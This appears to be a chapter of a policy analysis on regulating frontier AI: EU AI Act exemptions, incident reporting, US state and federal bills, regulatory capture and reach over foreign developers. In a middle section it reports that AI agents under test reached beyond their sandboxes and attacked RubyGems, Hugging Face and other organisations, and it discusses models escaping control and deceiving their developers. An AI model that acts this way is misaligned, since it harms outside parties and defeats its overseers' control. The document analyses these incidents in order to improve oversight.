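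A company could try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Banking law addresses this by treating companies under common control as one, and regulators would easily spot the tactic among so few developers. More fundamentally, Caputo (2025) points out that focusing on large developers spares users and lets regulators anticipate new capabilities by watching who is assembling the most computing power, but that this approach works less well if developers find other ways to improve their models.

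The approach would miss nearly everything that happens to the triage assistant after the upstream developer releases its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave narrow systems and many everyday uses to other laws. They also admit they have no very good answer if models well behind the frontier become able to help with biological weapons. Strict limits on owning or using such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation, so they recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient.

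American states have kept their frontier safety laws narrow in scope. By August 2026, three states had passed laws requiring safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group.

### Matching duties to each role

BSA, the software industry's trade group, wants each company's duties to depend on its role. BSA's *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* distinguishes developers, deployers and "integrators", which build other companies' models into their products and sometimes fine-tune them. A developer would describe how it designed and trained its model, an integrator would be responsible for its own changes, and a deployer would oversee the product in use and handle complaints. BSA compares this to privacy law, which has one set of duties for companies that decide why to process personal data and another for those that process it on their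 behalf.

Assigning each party a role would spare a hospital from vouching for training data it has never seen. But it wouldn't reduce the number of companies a regulator has to watch, and people who deliberately remove safeguards would ignore their assigned role.

BSA also assumes that a company's position in the chain largely determines what it can see, although contracts can change this, as they do on Amazon's Bedrock. If the law holds a developer responsible only for what it can already see, the developer has no reason to find out more. Nobody may then be responsible for faults that arise between companies, such as a transcription error that distorts a sepsis estimate. A role-based law would need to add a duty to share information and make somebody responsible for testing the finished product.

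### Light duties for most companies and heavy duties for a few

Governments can also regulate many parties but give some far heavier duties than others. The AI Act partly does this. It imposes a disclosure duty for almost any chatbot but requires catastrophic-risk assessments only for the most powerful models.

For downstream developers, light duties could mean recording which model and version they built on, passing on fault reports, and registering if they knowingly weaken safeguards, as Williams and colleagues propose. If the records took a technician ten hours a year, 18,000 companies would spend about €6 million a year in total, based on the average European labour cost of €32.70 an hour that the Commission uses. Maintaining a quality management system at each company would cost almost €1.3 billion.

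Light duties work best if someone other than the regulator can check them cheaply. A hospital can refuse to buy a product that comes without a version record, and software can compare a public register with the products on sale. If such checks caught half the companies that skipped a duty, and skipping it saved €500, a fine of little more than €1,000 would be enough to deter them. No similar check can show whether a company has tested its product thoroughly, so inspectors would still have to check that duty.

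A company with light duties could still create a serious risk, on purpose or by improving a model more than it realised. The regulator would need the power to impose heavier duties on that company without waiting for it to grow. It could use this power after a warning from a host or an upstream developer, or after a cluster of similar faults, and it could keep some inspections in reserve for such cases. But a company that works alone with downloaded weights and sells to nobody would produce none of these signals.

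## Exemptions, lobbying and companies beyond a regulator's reach

Even a well-staffed regulator can do little about activity that a rule doesn't cover. A company can weaken a rule without breaking it by fitting its work within an exemption, persuading lawmakers to change the rule, or operating where the rule doesn't apply. The EU had to confront the limits of its exemptions in 2026, after AI agents from several developers attacked other organisations during tests.

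### Tests that reached other organisations

Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026) describes an attack on RubyGems, a service that distributes software components, two months before the similar attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI replied that its agents had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks.

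Other developers had similar accidents. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission also called a special meeting of its 60 outside experts on 9 October to discuss models escaping control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *EU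 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the research exemption covers these tests

The AI Act has two exemptions for research. One covers AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The other covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. Some lawyers argue that the second exemption puts developers' internal tests beyond the Commission's reach.

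The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, sees no consensus on this. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company puts something on the market, which fits poorly with a model that has never been for sale.

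The Commission's case may be stronger for released models than for unreleased ones. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. A developer that has put a model on the market already has a provider's duties for it, and it would be odd if those duties lapsed whenever the developer's own staff tested it. The exemption most plausibly protects the unreleased model.

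The Commission would probably do better to rely on the duty to assess risks than to argue that a test which reaches a real company's systems has become a test in real-world conditions. The Act defines a test in real-world conditions as a deliberate, temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well.

Even if the Commission is right about the duty, some of its strongest powers would be of little use against an unreleased model. It can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only if the model is on the EU market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can also say it has shut the model down and now uses another one. He suggests that regulators clarify which safeguards they can demand, perhaps including limits on internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.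 Such limits would have helped RubyGems and Hugging Face more than a recall.

The exemption can also give developers a reason to delay release. If the heaviest duties begin at release, a developer can postpone them by keeping its best model for its own staff. It can still use the model for research, and outsiders still bear some of the risk. Each duty added at release strengthens this incentive unless internal use carries similar duties.

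### Smaller research projects

*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that academic researchers who publish models or code on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face alongside their papers may come under the Act. If the companies' lawyers are also right, a doctoral student who posts a small model could have legal duties that a company testing a much more dangerous one would not have.

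The boundary between exempt development and real-world testing can also be unclear for medical products. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains that a hospital trial may count as real-world testing, whereas technical checks unrelated to the product's clinical purpose may remain part of development. The exemption may still apply if the triage assistant runs in the background while engineers check that it connects to the records system, but probably not once nurses see its suggestions. The paper also describes ways a company might exploit the boundary, such as deploying the system offshore, adding live data to a simulation or splitting a model across several systems.

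### Incidents that companies need not report

A company can also avoid scrutiny if an incident falls just short of the legal definition. OpenAI told the AI Office about the attack on Hugging Face. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Act required this but may not require it for future incidents. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on RubyGems (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). But OpenAI filed one after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, an incident that harmed nobody and broke no critical infrastructure. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's definition.

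The AI Office received a report on an abandoned wiki but none on an attack that closed a working service to new users. The company influenced this outcome more than the severity of the incidents did. Hennis notes that the EU's code of practice, unlike the Act, mentions "near misses" and requires signatories to consider them when they reassess risks. A duty to report near misses would give companies less discretion over what they report to regulators.

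American state laws have a wider gap. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident exactly as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Most of that definition requires a kind of harm that the attack on Hugging Face did not cause, so the attack could count only under the part about models that deceive their developers. That part excludes tests designed to bring out such deception.

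The deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and fell far short of causing mass casualties. It is also unclear whether the agents deceived OpenAI or just used every available means to complete the task. Under the law, a company must therefore settle difficult questions about an incident before it has to report it, even though the report is meant to help officials answer those questions.

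### What open-source release exempts

The AI Act also exempts some developers from certain duties if they publish their models under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. A developer that meets these conditions doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training content. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, developers that charge for the model or forbid commercial use don't qualify for the exemption.

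There is good reason to exempt open-source models from documentation rules, because publishing a model lets outsiders examine it, and documentation costs could discourage universities and volunteers from sharing their work. But the published weights don't reveal which tests the developer ran or which faults it found. A medical-software company that builds on an open-source model may therefore receive less information than one that pays for access to a closed model.

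The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk, so its scope depends on how the EU identifies them. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a "student" model can learn many of a larger model's abilities through distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing power used to train the larger model doesn't count towards the student's total, so a developer could publish a highly capable model that stays below the systemic-risk threshold. The systemic-risk rules can also apply only to general-purpose models, and Slaughter and May warn that a specialised model, such as one that finds flaws in critical software, could be dangerous too.

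### Competing American rules

A company that dislikes a rule can also try to change it. Companies have many opportunities to do so in the United States, where rules for frontier developers are still taking shape. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, is voluntary. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December.

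| Measure | Whom it covers | Who can block a model | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies that sign | Nobody, under the accord itself | None |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Nobody | Is a state law |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same developers as SB 53 | Nobody | Is a state law |
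| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | Frontier developers | The federal government | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Developers of advanced models | The federal regulator, by refusing approval | Leaves stronger state laws in place |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Frontier developers, including models they use only internally | The Commerce Secretary | Leaves stronger state laws in place |

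The two state laws rely mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they write the framework themselves. Under SB 53, a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The EU's limit of 3% of revenue would allow a $15 million fine for a company with $500 million in revenue.

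All three federal proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

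The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and have them test models before internal use and before release. It is the only one of the six measures that clearly closes the gap in the rules that may have left the attack on Hugging Face uncovered. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Except for emergency powers to halt a model, most of its provisions would start only after 18 months. The draft has one Republican sponsor, so its passage is far from certain.

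### The argument over overriding state laws

A federal minimum leaves states free to demand more, but a federal law that overrides state rules sets a maximum, so any weakness in it applies across the whole country. A company that could not defeat SB 53 in California might avoid its requirements by supporting a milder federal law that overrides it.

In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could displace all three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the override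 would make it do more harm than good.

The June draft was stricter than state law in some respects. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk did not require all the deaths or damage to come from a single incident. Sixty deaths from the same fault in sixty hospitals might have counted under the draft, but probably would not in California. An incident also didn't have to cause harm to be reportable. But the draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, and it left out models that deceive their developers.

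The sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best*, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but mostly preserved states' authority over how people use AI. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte, the bill's leading Republican, has not formally joined it, possibly because of that change.

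The usual argument for overriding state laws is that companies should not have to follow fifty different sets of rules. This concern is reasonable for a small company that sells hiring tools across the country, but less persuasive for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the three states already use the same definition of a reportable incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in the United States and abroad on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. Congress could reduce duplication by letting one report satisfy several governments, while leaving states free to ask for more.

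### Anthropic's draft and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates said it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that the bill's wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

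A month later Anthropic faced the opposite criticism. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the government require outside testing and be able to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

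Regulatory capture occurs when a law or regulator comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. George Stigler gave the classic economic explanation in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies each gain a lot from a favourable rule, so they have good reason to lobby for it, while the costs are spread across many people who each lose little. Suppose a rule is worth €50 million to each of five developers and costs ten million customers €30 each. Society would be €50 million worse off, but each developer would still gain enough to justify hiring lobbyists, while no customer would lose enough to do the same.

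Companies can benefit from a rule that is too weak, which is what safety advocates suspected of the leaked draft. They can also benefit from an expensive rule that their smaller rivals can't afford, which is what a charge like Sacks's usually means. European privacy law shows that this danger is real, since large suppliers gained market share after it took effect. The game by Laufer and colleagues suggests that companies may sincerely want regulation up to a certain level but oppose anything stricter.

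It makes more sense to judge each provision by whom it would burden than by who proposed it. Mandatory outside testing has fixed costs, so it could protect large developers from smaller competitors unless the law exempts them. The waiting period is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would mostly slow the companies that already have the strongest models, including Anthropic. The leaked draft's court requirement would have protected any developer from an arbitrary decision, but it would also have slowed the government's response. People could easily copy an open-weight model's weights before anyone proved that the danger was imminent.

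Companies also influence regulators through the experts who advise them. The Commission's panel of 60 experts includes Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, one of the assessors working inside OpenAI. Panel members serve in a personal capacity, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. Excluding everyone with such ties would deprive regulators of people who understand the models, so it is more practical to require disclosure and bar experts from advising on their own clients.

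### How EU law applies to foreign companies

Most frontier developers are outside the EU, so the AI Act would achieve little if it applied only to European companies. It therefore covers anyone who places a model or system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign providers and deployers of AI systems if people in the EU use the output. For example, the Act applies to a Texan company that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Dublin, even if its computers are in Texas.

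Slaughter and May observe that the rule on output could reach much further than this. Read literally, the rule might bring an Indian provider under the Act because of an image generated in India and shared on European social media. According to the Commission's guidelines on transparency, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not be enough by itself. The guidelines don't make clear what a provider must do to show that a use was unauthorised, and terms of use alone may not be sufficient.

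A foreign provider of a general-purpose model must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing the model on the market, unless the open-source exemption applies. The representative checks that the technical documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and cooperates with the AI Office. It must resign if it believes the provider is breaking the Act, and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials a contact in their own jurisdiction, but the representative can't redesign a model or disconnect an agent.

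The EU's main leverage is access to its customers. If a developer earns €500 million a year in Europe and compliance costs €50 million, it will comply. It may then apply the change everywhere, because running a separate European version of a model can take a lot of computing power. Slaughter and May cite Anthropic's method for marking generated text as an example of a change made globally to satisfy EU rules. Other developers may delay features or whole products in Europe, which can leave European users with older models.

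### Open-weight models from abroad

Controlling market access gives regulators less leverage over a developer that gives its model away. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and anyone in Europe can download them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the EU market, so the law may apply to Moonshot even if the company has no office there.

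Moonshot's duties for Kimi K2 might be light. Its technical report (2025) says the model uses 32 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token puts the training compute at about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is enough to make the model general-purpose, but less than a third of the threshold for systemic risk. If the model's licence qualified as open source, Moonshot would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, but not technical documentation or a representative. Newer Kimi models may have crossed the systemic-risk threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

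Designation would give Moonshot full duties to test the model and reduce its risks, but enforcing them would be difficult. If a company has no European assets, the Commission can fine it but may be unable to collect the money. The Commission can also ask the provider to withdraw the model, but it cannot recall copies already downloaded. A European authority might use other laws to make a hosting site block the download page for European visitors, who could then look for a copy elsewhere.

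The EU has much more control over companies that build products on Kimi. A medical-software company that sells a triage assistant in Europe must show that the finished product meets the high-risk requirements once they apply, wherever the model came from. In theory, Kimi's developer, Moonshot, would have to sign a written agreement with the company on sharing information, but a small company may never get a reply. It would then have to test the model more thoroughly itself or choose a supplier that cooperates.

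A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, does not let companies based in the EU use the multimodal models directly, though it allows people there to use products that contain them. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU market and another company sells a product there that contains the model, the Commission's guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. It then has a provider's duties, although it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

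None of this affects a person who downloads a model and uses it privately for an attack. An American power to block releases would be limited in the same way, because officials could stop a company in California before it published a model but might not hear of a Chinese model until its weights were online.

### Minimums that companies cannot waive

Laws can remove some of these options by setting requirements that a company cannot change through its own documents. SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company can still weaken them. A stronger law would specify which dangers every frontier developer must test for and what level of protection it must reach, and would not let a developer lower that level because of what a rival does. The same principle could apply to contracts. A chatbot company that knows customers often use its product for hiring should not escape its duty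 to help them just by prohibiting that use in its terms.

Lawmakers who set fixed minimums may choose the wrong test or fail to update it. They could write the duty to contain dangerous models into law and let a regulator revise the technical requirements. Arnold and Llerena similarly recommend giving agencies limited power to adjust which incidents companies must report.

### Paying for an independent regulator

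The power to block a model is of little use to a regulator that cannot evaluate the model in time. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute thinks government evaluations could be faster and more independent than those from a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier laboratories. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over that of the other two bills.

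A levy on developers could pay for this work without depending on annual budget negotiations. The EU already charges the largest online platforms a supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide annual net income. That formula would work badly for AI because a developer that makes a loss would pay nothing. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise €5 million from a developer with €10 billion in revenue, and €50 million from ten such developers. The 160 staff that Pour Demain recommends for the AI Office would cost €24 million a year, assuming €150,000 each.

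Industry money can lead to regulatory capture if companies negotiate what they get in return. The US Food and Drug Administration agrees performance goals with drug companies every five years as part of the fee renewal process. An AI levy would be safer if the law fixed the formula and companies had no say in how the regulator spent the money. The levy should also be the same whether the regulator approves a model or blocks it.

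### Reviewing the exemptions

The research exemption could depend on whether a model is contained instead of whether it has been released. A university could freely test a model on an isolated computer. A developer testing agents skilled at hacking would have to meet security standards and report any escape, even if nobody was hurt and the model was years from sale. This would cover the tests that caused trouble in 2026 without adding much work for ordinary researchers.

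Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies report on internal models periodically, give rapid notice only of the most severe incidents, and be allowed to combine and anonymise some of the information. These reports need not be public. Arnold and Llerena also warn against duties that apply only if a company carries out a risk assessment, because the company could avoid them by not looking for risks. A review could check for such avoidance by comparing how many incidents each developer reports with how much testing it does.

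The open-source exemption needs a different review. Because computing power is a poor guide to what a model can do, officials could assess what open models can do after fine-tuning and remove the exemption from those that pass a threshold for dangerous capabilities. This would have little effect after a model is published, so developers of the most capable models would need to share test results in advance. Smaller projects could keep the exemption.

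### Agreements between countries

Countries can extend their reach by sharing information. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under suitable agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States seek information this way, since the AI Office may learn of American companies' incidents before American officials do. They find it confusing that some state laws restrict sharing information about internal models, which is probably the information most relevant to national security.

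Common standards would also make it harder for developers to play governments off against each other. Tech Policy Press' *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* suggests that the international network of AI safety institutes could build on the evaluations, documents and incident reports that the AI Act requires. If several large markets accepted the same evidence, a developer would save money by producing it once and would gain less from moving to another jurisdiction. But each government would need to be able to reject weak evidence, or developers would send their models to the most lenient evaluator.

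China was not among the network's founding members, so such an agreement would not bind Moonshot. Governments could still agree to buy products built on open-weight models only if the developer had tested modified versions before release. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to run the tests, and Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that at least one of them can. To stop a dangerous model from being published at all, governments would need China's cooperation and a way to check that every developer there complied.
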